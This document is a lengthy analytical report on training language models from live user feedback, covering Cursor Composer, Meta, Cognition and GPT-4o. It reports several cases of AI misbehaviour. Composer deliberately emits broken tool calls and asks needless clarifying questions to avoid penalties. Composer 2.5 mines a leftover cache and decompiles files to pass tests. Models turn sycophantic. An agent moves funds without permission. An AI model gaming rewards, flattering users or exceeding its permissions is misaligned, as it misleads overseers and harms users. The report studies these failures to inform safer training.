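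Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a task. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Each failed attempt made further attempts less likely. Because the probabilities of all actions add up to one, the alternatives, including broken calls, became more likely even if training never rewarded them directly.

For much the same reason, Tab makes no suggestion when its confidence is low. Cursor wanted that behavior from Tab, but it wanted Composer to attempt hard tasks. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the problem. Their fix was to count broken tool calls as negative examples.

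The other hack was harder to spot because it involved asking clarifying questions, which is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, so it isn't penalised for code it doesn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question instead. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to avoid edits remained no matter how rarely the model made them. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not intervened.

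Tab's reward prevents this because a suggestion has a higher expected reward than silence once its chance of acceptance passes 25%. Jackson and colleagues attribute the lack of such a threshold for Composer to a "quirk" in the reward, which they do not describe. One simple reward that would have this effect gives −1 for an edit the user undoes and 0 for a kept edit or a question. Under that rule, asking never scores lower than editing, even when the model is almost certain to get the edit right.

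Cursor caught this hack by monitoring the model's behaviour, then changed the reward until the editing rate was stable. This rate mattered because other measures could have looked better as the problem grew, since users will keep a larger share of a model's edits if it makes only safe ones.

Both hacks let the model escape a penalty by not doing the work. Asking a clarifying question could therefore be the nearest unblocked strategy once broken calls are penalised, though Jackson and colleagues do not report that fixing one problem led to the other. Whether training led to more or fewer questions also depended on the reward. Composer asked too many, while training on heart reactions made Meta's assistant ask fewer.

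### Whether a reward hack works as a bug report

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects data and converts it into reward. But they argue that live users are also more likely to expose the cheating. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, with no check from outside the benchmark. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "becomes a bug report" that the company can use to improve its training.

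Some independent work supports the claim that benchmarks miss what users notice. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) observes that most agent benchmarks assume full automation, although in practice people work alongside agents. Cassano also says that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks that would earn reward only there. Live training removes this particular problem.

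However, the two hacks are weak evidence that users catch cheating. Users who received broken tool calls may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding the data that would have shown it. Cursor noticed the clarifying questions through its own monitoring, and users' reactions, as the reward counted them, had encouraged the behaviour.

Companies can also monitor simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes exercises in which an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model must rebuild it well enough to pass the program's tests. In one case, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found both tricks with AI monitoring agents, and no customer was affected.

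Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. This is true by definition, but it gives no reassurance about reward hacking, which occurs when the reward doesn't capture what users want.

Their argument is strongest for failures that users notice quickly. If Composer writes code that won't run, the programmer will probably undo it or complain, and most of this feedback arrives within an hour. A model also can't easily convince a programmer that code works when it produces an error message. In this respect, live training is safer for coding than for companionship or advice, where users may like a reply that harms them.

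Users' reactions are a weaker signal for defects that nobody sees at first. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a new setting silently changes a program's output from timestamps to fractions. Each file looks correct on its own, and a reader has to trace the data through three files to find the error. A programmer who misses it will keep the edit, and a reward based on kept edits will count it as a success. An experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that training can make this worse. Programming students in the experiment accepted more wrong programs after the model had been trained for human approval.

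Some harm also builds up across many edits that each look acceptable. *Cursor AI Adoption Increases Development Velocity Temporarily*, by wek, summarises a study that compared GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. Adoption sped up development for a while, but it caused a lasting increase in code complexity and in warnings from software that checks code for likely faults. Those problems later became major causes of slower development. The study measured the overall effect of adopting Cursor, so it doesn't show that live training contributed, but it does show that programmers can welcome a tool that causes problems later.

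Cursor could wait longer before judging an edit, and its Keep Rate already uses fixed intervals, but waiting conflicts with the need for on-policy data. At one release every five hours, a defect that surfaced after three weeks would come from a model about 100 versions old. Feedback that arrives quickly enough to use in the loop is therefore the least likely to reveal slow harm. Averages across all users can also hide harm to a minority, as they did in the laboratory study of simulated users.

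### Cognition's slower loop

Cognition, which makes the code editor Windsurf, has also trained on live signals. *RL in Real Life*, an essay from the venture capital firm Greylock, names Cognition and Cursor as early adopters of tuning code suggestions based on whether users accept them. For SWE-check, a model that looks for bugs in a programmer's latest changes, Cognition and its partner Applied Compute chose a slower method.

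They trained the model in a sandbox, on changes to real software whose bugs were already known. In the example that Feng and colleagues give, developers had later fixed the bug, and the training data linked the fix to the change that introduced the bug. Such data can include defects that no user would have reported within an hour.

Between training runs, Cognition's staff tried each version in their own work, and their complaints shaped the next one. When an early model flagged too much harmless code, Cognition changed the training target to put more weight on precision, the share of reported bugs that are real. When another kept reporting problems that it could have ruled out by looking up a definition, the team gave it a tool for finding definitions and trained it again.

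Cognition did make one user signal part of the reward. It measured how long its staff waited before switching away from SWE-check and used this to set a penalty for slowness. The penalty for each run was based on the share of people who would have left before it finished. If 60% had left within 30 seconds, for instance, a 30-second run would incur a penalty of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When Feng and colleagues trained on accuracy and speed together from the start, the model tended to become very fast but miss real bugs. They got better results by training for accuracy first and adding the penalty for slowness in a shorter second phase. At first the model became faster with little loss of accuracy, but pushing further made it noticeably worse, so they chose a point in between. Composer's 10.3% reduction in delay could in principle hide a similar loss of accuracy, but complaints fell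 at the same time, which makes that less likely.

The final SWE-check model matched Claude Opus 4.6, a much slower model, on held-out examples of the kind it had trained on. On bugs from Cognition's own code, it trailed by 0.29 on a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of real bugs found, though training had narrowed the gap from 0.49. Cognition's method thus has a drawback that Cursor's partly avoids, since a model trained in a sandbox may do worse on the code its users actually write. But Cognition could discard a bad version before any customer saw it.

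### Longer tasks and rarer feedback

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users giving input only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be less frequent but, they argue, clearer, because users would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Cassano said Cursor was trying to shorten its training cycle for now, but would eventually have to lengthen it as tasks grew.

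Judging the finished result makes it harder to tell which of the model's actions helped or hurt. Composer 2.5's training includes a partial remedy, which Cursor calls targeted textual feedback. If the model calls a nonexistent tool once among hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action. It then trains the model to give those probabilities without the hint. This can correct faults that Cursor already knows how to recognise, but not ones that no one has noticed.

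Longer tasks would probably weaken the bug-report argument too. A user who returns to several hours of the model's work is likely to check whether the program runs and read only some of the code. Hidden defects would be more likely to go unnoticed, and a reward hack could spread further before users complained.

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. These could suit local habits better than a general model. But each version would learn from fewer people, which makes the feedback noisier. And if a team routinely overlooks a certain kind of fault, its reactions would teach the model that the fault is acceptable.

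Cursor's priorities have changed since it made these plans. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, according to Cursor (2026), and the product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). Cursor now develops models with SpaceXAI, the business name of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Cursor says the reinforcement learning run for Grok 4.7, the later of two joint models, was weighted towards problems that take many hours.

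SpaceXAI states that the earlier model, Grok 4.6, received additional training on anonymised records of how people work in Cursor. Notes on a 2026 talk by Cursor's Robinson (AI Engineer, 2026) describe a slower process in which Cursor sorts users' thumbs ratings and comments into weaknesses to address in future versions. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes training on generated examples and simulated tasks but does not mention live reactions, so it is unclear whether the joint models go through a retraining cycle like Composer's.

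## How much optimization pressure user feedback puts on language models

Cursor updates its models every few hours and Meta updated its character chatbots every few weeks, but release frequency alone doesn't show how much optimization pressure user feedback puts on a model. The pressure also depends on how much each round of training can change the model, how much weight user feedback has in the reward, and how many versions the company chooses between. Researchers have worked out limits for some of these quantities, but companies publish few of the numbers needed to use them.

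### Ways to measure the pressure

The usual measure of optimization pressure is the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Best-of-N sampling is the easiest case to calculate. The model writes N replies to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. A reply can win only if the model writes it, so this method cannot make any reply more than N times as likely as before. With N = 4, a begging reply that appeared once in a million replies will appear at most four times in a million.

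Drift therefore cannot exceed ln N. To find a tighter limit, rank all possible replies by score and give each a position u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The starting model's replies are spread evenly over these positions, while the best of N replies has position u with density N·u^(N−1). Drift is the average logarithm of that density. Among winning replies the average of ln u is −1/N, so the drift is:

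ln N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 4, this is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats.

This formula gives an upper limit on the drift, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Many papers, including *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had treated it as exact. The true drift is lower when the model is likely to write the same reply more than once. In the business-plan example, which has only two replies, best-of-4 with a reward model that always prefers flattery raises the flattering reply from 5% to 18.5%, a drift of 0.12 nats, which is under a fifth of the limit. Long replies rarely repeat word for word, so for real chatbots the formula is close to exact.

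Drift also limits how much a model can improve. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, if the gold reward varies between replies along a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a drift of K nats can raise its average by at most σ√(2K). A drift of 0.64 nats allows a gain of at most 1.13σ, and doubling that limit takes four times the drift. The proof relies only on the normal distribution, so the limit also applies to an unwanted trait, such as how flattering a reply is, if that trait is normally distributed.

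KL divergence is a poor way to compare different training methods. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same gain. Some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

Picking the best of k finished versions of a model adds at most log₂ k bits of optimization pressure, because that many bits are enough to identify the winner. A company that A/B tests eight versions therefore adds at most three bits, and fewer if the test is noisy. Training makes a separate choice for every prompt, so it can absorb far more information from users. But releasing a version affects every conversation at once, so even three bits can matter a great deal.

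The weight of the user signal is easy to report but hard to interpret without knowing how much each signal's scores vary. Suppose a company gives thumbs a weight of 0.1 and helpfulness a weight of 0.7. If the thumbs scores vary seven times as much as the helpfulness scores from one reply to the next, the two signals exert equal optimization pressure.

### Why rounds do not simply add up

The effect of repeated rounds depends on which model the KL penalty is measured against. Suppose the business-plan chatbot is trained with β = 1 and users' reactions never change. If the penalty is always measured against the original model, the second round changes nothing, because the first already found the best policy under that penalty.

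If each round uses the latest release as its reference, the changes compound. Each round multiplies a reply's probability by exp(reward/β), so ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1. The flattering reply rises from 5% to 7% after one round and to 51% after ten. After 100 rounds, which would take about three weeks at one round every five hours, the begging reply makes up 99.99% of answers.

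A limit on drift per round would not catch this. None of the first ten rounds moves the model more than about 0.011 nats from the previous release, yet the total drift from the original model is 0.87 nats. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so small steps in the same direction produce a total drift larger than the sum of the drifts per round. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that drift grew approximately with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

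Real feedback loops differ from this calculation in two ways. Training usually stops well short of the best policy, and users' reactions change as the model does, whereas the calculation holds them fixed. If people tire of flattery, its reward falls and the process slows down.

### The over-optimization curves

The classic measurements of too much pressure date from 2022 and are now history, since they used models much smaller than today's. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a model with 1.2 billion weights trained against proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion weights. A reward model with 6 billion weights provided the gold reward. With d standing for the square root of the drift in nats, the gold reward R followed one formula for each method:

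- Best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data, and b was smaller when the proxy reward model was larger. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The gain drops to zero when drift reaches four times its value at the peak under best-of-N, and about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning. Beyond that point, the model is worse than it would be without any optimization against the proxy. The best-of-N formula was fitted to values of N up to 1,000 and then predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

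Random error in the proxy would only slow the gain, so it cannot explain the fall. The researchers attribute most of the fall to how the proxy scores unusual replies. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary replies that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length when the extra text no longer helps.

Over-optimization can happen even without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse.

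The 2022 formulas also predict that collecting fresh feedback helps. If a company divides the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold reward rises by b·d·ln k, assuming a and b stay the same in every round.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model for four rounds. In each round, a larger reward model stood in for people and compared the latest version's answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model on those comparisons. The proxies became more accurate, but the gains mostly levelled off after three rounds. The best approach was to keep all the earlier comparisons and restart the language model from its original version each round.

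When training instead continued from the latest version, drift accumulated across rounds. The model over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round from a blend of earlier versions worked better on average but did not fix the worst runs. If training on live feedback behaves the same way, a company that notices over-optimization should go back to an older model, because new feedback alone may not fix the current one.

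The 2026 paper on scaling laws adds a limit on the gain in gold reward, σ√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible replies that suit a typical prompt. Even with p at its maximum of 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. In tests with a gold reward model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the best gain grew with the square root of ln M, as predicted, even when random noise had reversed about a third of the labels.

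They conclude that a company should let drift grow only about as fast as the logarithm of its data. By that standard, a popular chatbot's millions of ratings justify only slightly more drift than a few hundred thousand would.

All these experiments assume that the labels reflect what the developer wants, apart from random error. But users' ratings can be consistently biased. If users rate flattery highly, the next reward model trained on their ratings will score it highly too, and more data will reinforce the error. The 2022 paper acknowledges this second gap, between labels and what people actually want, but does not measure it. Live training could therefore go wrong sooner than the curves suggest.

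### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty can always contain a faulty reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. This result is also old by now, but it is a mathematical proof that does not depend on model size.

The amount of optimization pressure depends on how often the reward signal contains extreme errors. Suppose that one reply in a million exploits a fault in the reward model and scores 10,000, while ordinary replies score around 0. Training that raises this reply's frequency to one in a thousand adds about 10 to the average reward without making users better off. The model drifts only 0.006 nats from its starting point, because 999 replies in a thousand are still ordinary.

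If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are not extremely rare, examples like this exist at every scale. Kwa and colleagues proved that some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily little drift, yet are no more useful than the starting model. They also expect a cap on drift to favour rare but severe exploitation, because making a bad reply worse can earn more reward without adding drift.

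If the errors have a light tail and are unrelated to a reply's true value, and that value has no upper limit, the model keeps improving as the penalty is weakened. In practice, the errors probably are related to true value. The 2022 curves fell even though reward models seem to have light tails, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that replies with large errors also tend to be bad.

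Two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion weights, gave 16,000 ordinary chatbot replies scores that looked close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting. Using its best result 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of drift and raised reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find more, and the theorem does not show that untested reward models are safe from exploitation.

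Raw thumbs ratings cannot cause this failure, because when the reward never exceeds 1, a reply that appears once in a thousand times can add at most 0.001 to the average reward. Unlimited measures such as watch time or messages sent are riskier. Facebook's uncapped post scores show how extreme an engagement score can become. Capping such a measure prevents the failure but can create a new one. For instance, if a trading program's profits and losses count only up to a limit, their size beyond that limit doesn't affect its training.

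### Rare and ambiguous signals

Users rarely give hearts, but a learned reward model can still apply steady optimization pressure. Han and colleagues trained for about 10,000 steps with 128 examples in each, more than a million examples in total, and their classifier's score guided many of them. Showing a million replies to users would have produced only about a thousand hearts. The pressure favours whatever the classifier associates with hearts, including goodbyes.

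Clicks and reading times are more common but harder to interpret. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. In ordinary search, spending more than 30 seconds on a page is a sign of satisfaction. After a summary, the same behavior could mean that the summary failed to answer the question, or that it made the reader curious about something else. They collected 6,589 searches that users had rated for satisfaction on a five-point scale. Then they trained a language model to interpret each action in context before predicting the rating, and it did better than the existing methods they compared it with. If a company used such a model as a reward, it would be training its chatbot to satisfy another model's interpretation of users, which could also contain exploitable errors.

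More observation may not reveal what users really want. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, but misperceives some of them. Suppose the person mistakes 40% of failures for successes. An option that works half the time then seems to work 70% of the time. The person will choose in exactly the same pattern as someone who perceives accurately and has an option that really does work 70% of the time. Anyone who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two people they are watching, even after a million choices.

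If the person instead discounts bad news more as their confidence grows, they may stay with a worse option forever. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect this kind of bias by making the person's favourite option fail several times in a row, because an unbiased person would give it up. A company could hardly make its own product fail on purpose to run this test, but it could ask users later how a piece of advice turned out.

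### What OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have disclosed

The table compares the best-documented cases, using the companies' own accounts. For Meta, it covers the heart experiment and leaves out the character chatbots, whose reward came mostly from paid annotators.

| | OpenAI, GPT-4o update | Meta, heart experiment | Cursor Tab | Cursor Composer 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Hearts, through a classifier | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Kept edits and signs of satisfaction |
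| Weight | Undisclosed | 0.1 or 0.3, beside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety | Main part of the reward | Undisclosed |
| Update interval | Two to three months between major updates | One experiment, with one to two days of training | 1.5 to 2 hours | About five hours |
| Scale | About 500 million weekly users | A million training conversations; at least a million prompts per version in the live test | More than 400 million requests a day | Billions of tokens per cycle |
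| Effect | Preferred in the A/B test, but markedly sycophantic | Hearts up 9.7% or 28%; helpfulness and safety down | 21% fewer suggestions; accept rate up 28% | Edits kept 2.28% more often; 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages |
| Undisclosed | Number of ratings; result without the thumbs signal | Strength of the KL penalty | Exact reward formula | Full reward; margins of error |

These accounts don't report total drift in nats, so outsiders cannot place any of the models on an over-optimization curve. Cursor runs by far the most rounds, so the reference model for each round is especially important there.

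Companies disclose more about when they may use conversations than about how they use them. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumer users to choose whether it could train Claude on their chats and coding sessions. OpenAI and Google already used consumer chats to improve their models unless people opted out, and they excluded business customers' data by default.

A privacy policy that permits training on conversations doesn't show whether the company rewards the model for users' approval. The company might use chats only to find common mistakes, or to give the model realistic questions and have experts judge its answers. Neither use would put much pressure on the model to please users. OpenAI's admission that thumbs ratings were part of the reward is more informative, but the company made it only after the update had gone wrong.

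### Pressure within a conversation

A model can also respond to feedback without any change to its weights. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that writes social media posts and can see how much engagement its earlier posts received. Each new version builds on the most successful one, and the posts become more engaging but also more toxic. The paper also describes a second kind of feedback loop, in which feedback changes the model's plan. For example, a model paying a bill may get an error because the account has too little money, and then move funds from another account without permission.

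The weights never change in such a loop, so the measured drift between two versions of the model would be zero, and a KL penalty during training does nothing once the conversation has begun. Tests that ask each question only once would also miss the problem. To detect it, a developer has to run the loop for several rounds and see how the outputs change.

### Learning from conversations without a reward

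Several methods from 2026 train models on what happens after a reply, with no ratings or reward model. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses a chatbot's ability to correct itself after a user complains. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects. The method shows the model the objection and calculates how likely it would now be to write each word of its original answer. If a word's probability falls from 60% to 20%, the natural logarithm of the ratio is −1.1, and training makes that word less likely in similar situations. Training makes words whose probability rises more likely.

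Researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations between users and older OpenAI models. One model with 8 billion weights improved on all five benchmarks. For example, it followed instructions 85.0% of the time, up from 83.9%. A model half that size gained much more on general chat, rising from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard prompts.

The method avoids the errors of a separate reward model, but it still optimizes for users' preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, it amounts to maximizing the hidden reward of the user in the conversation. If the owner of the business plan replies that the chatbot failed to see how brilliant the idea is, the model will probably be more flattering after reading that message, and training would make it more flattering even without such a message. The five benchmarks cover instructions,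 general chat, creative writing, mathematics and knowledge, so they would not reveal this change.

Online Experiential Learning, which Dong and colleagues at Microsoft tested on puzzle games, uses the model's own notes instead of a user's message. Performance levelled off as the notes grew longer, and training them into the weights allowed further progress. Nobody checks the notes against correct answers, so a wrong lesson could enter the weights and influence the behaviour from which the model draws its next lessons. In a game, a wrong lesson will usually make the model lose, but a user may be satisfied with a response based on one, and the error may go unnoticed.

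*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a study of code completion at Tencent, trains a model on the code that programmers finally leave in place. When the tool makes a suggestion, the software records the code just before and after it. Once the programmer moves on, the software treats whatever is now between those two points as the right answer. A language model trims this to the length of a single suggestion, and the completion model learns to produce it. In live use, programmers accepted 35.7% of suggestions, up from 25.7%.

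The programmer's finished code is a harder training target to game than a rating. A model trained on acceptance can raise its score by suggesting only obvious code, which Cursor's engineers had to prevent, but a model trained on the finished code has to match what the programmer needed. The finished code also contains the correction, while a rejection shows only that something was wrong. One weakness, which Cursor's kept edits share, is that any fault the programmer misses is treated as correct.

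## What cannot be undone when the training environment is the real world

A developer can tolerate a lot of optimization pressure if bad trials have no lasting effects. A model that loses a game of Sokoban can start over, but a user who has acted on bad advice cannot return to their earlier situation. Most of the mathematics of trial-and-error learning covers only cases like the game, where every trial can be reset.

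### Why learning theory relies on resets

Reinforcement learning usually divides experience into episodes. After each episode, a reset returns the environment to its starting state, so a mistake can ruin at most one episode. Theorists who drop the reset typically assume that no action has irreversible effects. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, in one way or another, that no single mistake is too harmful.

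Suppose an agent can repeat a familiar action that earns half a point per round or try a new one. In one possible world, the new action earns a full point every time. In another, it is a trap, and the agent earns nothing from then on. If the agent has 1,000 episodes of ten rounds each and starts afresh in each episode, trying the new action once loses at most 5 of the 5,000 points it could earn from the familiar action. If it has a single life of 10,000 rounds, trying the new action at the start loses all 5,000 points in the world with the trap, while never trying it misses out on 5,000 points in the other world. No learning rule does well in both worlds, because they look identical until the agent tries the new action.

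The usual guarantees also allow a great deal of harm. Theorists measure an algorithm by its regret, the gap between its reward and the reward a good policy would have received, and they normally require only that the average regret per round shrink towards zero. An algorithm that has caused 10,000 disasters after 100 million rounds and 100,000 after 10 billion meets that standard, because disasters become rarer per round even as their total grows.

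*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists "safe exploration" among five problems for machine learning research. Common methods explore by acting at random or by assuming that untried actions are good, without trying to avoid danger. In an Atari game the worst result is a lost life, but a robot helicopter can fly into the ground. An engineer can program the helicopter to climb whenever it gets too low, which works well when only a few things can go wrong and the engineer knows all of them in advance. Nobody knows everything that can go wrong in conversations with hundreds of millions of people. The paper also suggests exploring in simulation, or only where even the worst action is recoverable. Training on live feedback takes place outside simulation, and exploring only where mistakes are recoverable requires knowing which conversations are safe to experiment on.

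### Asking for help before acting

People avoid many traps because somebody warns them. Plaut and colleagues built this into a model of learning. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right thing to do. The payoff for a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. The model multiplies the payoffs instead of adding them, because the agent has to survive every round.

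If a chatbot does lasting harm in one of every million conversations, its chance of getting through 100 million conversations without any lasting harm is about e^−100, which is effectively zero.

The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life it can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It therefore needs a way to apply advice from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that using the mentor's answer from a situation at distance d from the current one raises the risk by at most L·d, where L is a constant.

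The paper's first result is that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help falls to zero over time, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even though the mentor never would. For example, suppose that situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, that L is 1, and that the line is divided into 10,000 equal stretches, with the safe action possibly changing from one stretch to the next. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds learns the safe action in at most 1,000 stretches. It has to guess in the rest, and about 450,000 of its guesses will be wrong. Because the stretches are so short, a wrong guess causes a catastrophe only 1 time in 40,000 on average, but with so many wrong guesses the agent has less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of avoiding one.

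The positive result also assumes that the mentor follows one of a known set of policies simple enough for ordinary online learning. The agent keeps a weight for each policy in the set. It occasionally asks for help at random and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor's answer, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action, which limits how bad each mistake can be. Over time, both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help approach zero.

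The share of rounds in which the algorithm asks a question can fall very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit on the number of questions in T rounds is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Over 100 million rounds, the limit is about 5 million questions when n is 1, but about 65 million when n is 10. A conversation takes far more than ten numbers to describe. The algorithm might need fewer questions than the limit, but the theorem gives little assurance to a company that wants a chatbot to answer almost everything unaided.

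Users' ratings also can't replace the mentor, because the mentor advises the agent before it acts, while users rate a reply after it has had its effect. Plaut and colleagues assume a mentor who is almost always safe, but a thumbs-up may come from someone the reply has harmed. A closer equivalent would be a chatbot that hands risky conversations to a trained person, which works only if the model detects the risk and enough people are on duty.

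### When errors correct themselves

In 2021 Paul Christiano, who had disputed Yudkowsky's article on unblocked strategies, described a setting in which a developer could do without such precautions. He calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of the AI's decisions matters very little to us, and we care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain.

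In that setting, live training is an advantage. A developer who keeps training a model, unlike one who trains it once, does not have to foresee situations missing from the training data. When the inputs change, the model may behave badly for a while, but its bad decisions become training data and the next version does better. Each error does little harm, so the total harm while the model adapts is small. Even if an AI tried to seize resources, training would correct it before it did anything irreversible. The remaining problem is finding a good objective, which Christiano wanted to isolate and work on first.

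Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the final outcome, assuming the AI behaves well afterwards. Let k be the number of decisions the AI makes before training on a given decision can take effect. The goal is to lose no more than a fixed multiple of ρ·k·√T over T decisions, compared with an aligned model. Four times as many decisions then allow only twice the loss, so the allowed average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. Standard algorithms achieve this for simple (convex) problems. He argues that neural networks should come close, though he has no proof.

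The argument is sound within limits, and it describes some products well. If Cursor Tab suggests a bad line of code, the programmer rejects it and nothing is lost. Some of OpenAI's reasoning after the GPT-4o update is similar. OpenAI wrote that its tests would not catch everything, and that for subtle changes in tone or style, "real-world use helps us spot problems".

The condition fails for a chatbot in several ways. One reply can matter enormously to one person, which makes ρ large. OpenAI acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and this raised the stakes of its replies whether or not the model had changed. The number k is also large, because it counts decisions, not hours, and a single version answers everyone. A flaw that takes a day to notice has by then appeared in a day of conversations worldwide.

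Retraining also corrects only the errors that show up in the reward signal. Christiano's argument assumes a perfect objective, and he says we cannot hope to compute the true value of each decision. If users give a thumbs-up to a flattering reply, another round of training makes the flattery worse.

Last, and less obviously, the argument assumes that the model doesn't influence the people who gather the data and retrain it. But the model learns from users, and it can change what they approve of and make them unwilling to see it corrected. Christiano himself warns that a low-stakes world could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which humans understand.

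### What a rollback restores

Suppose a new version of a chatbot does lasting harm in one conversation per million, and the developer withdraws it after 100 million conversations, which is not a large number for a service like ChatGPT. The expected number of harms is 100. Restoring the old version prevents further harm from the new one but does not undo the harm already done.

A harm this rare is also hard to find beforehand. A test of 100,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing a case, and raising the chance to 95% takes about three million conversations. Even if a case appeared, someone would still have to recognise it as harmful.

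These are the main things that a feedback loop changes, and what a developer can do about each:

| What changed | Can the developer restore it? |
|---|---|
| Instructions given to the model | Yes, within hours |
| Model weights | Yes, within about a day, if it kept the old version |
| Logged conversations | Partly. It can delete them, but not from models already trained on them |
| Text that users copied or posted | No |
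| What users came to believe | No. It can publish a correction, which some of them will read |
| Attachment to the chatbot | No, and withdrawing the model may hurt the people most attached to it |
| Money spent, medicine stopped, relationships ended | No |

Later models learn from the logs, which is how emoji habits passed between versions of Meta's character chatbots. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback does not mention removing that week's conversations from future training data. Text that has spread beyond the company is even harder to remove. For instance, some of the tweets Microsoft deleted after Tay's launch survive as screenshots.

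Beliefs are harder to trace than text. Williams and colleagues' simulated users disappeared when each conversation ended, but real people keep the opinions they form. Cheng and colleagues' experiments don't show how long an affirming chatbot's effect on people's view of a quarrel lasted, but if it keeps someone from apologizing, that can change a friendship long after the effect has worn off.

### GPT-4o's lasting effects

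OpenAI rolled back its April 2025 update successfully by engineering standards, but no one has counted the actions people took on the model's advice in the days before the rollback.

The most serious claims about GPT-4o have led to lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. The Associated Press reported seven more lawsuits that November, on behalf of six adults and one minor, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

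Many of the private suits in California's state courts now form a single coordinated proceeding, which was still adding cases in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints in two days that month, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states will consider similar claims in parallel. The states argue that OpenAI's models flattered users and imitated human emotion to increase engagement and build dependence, and that the company made unfounded claims about safety.

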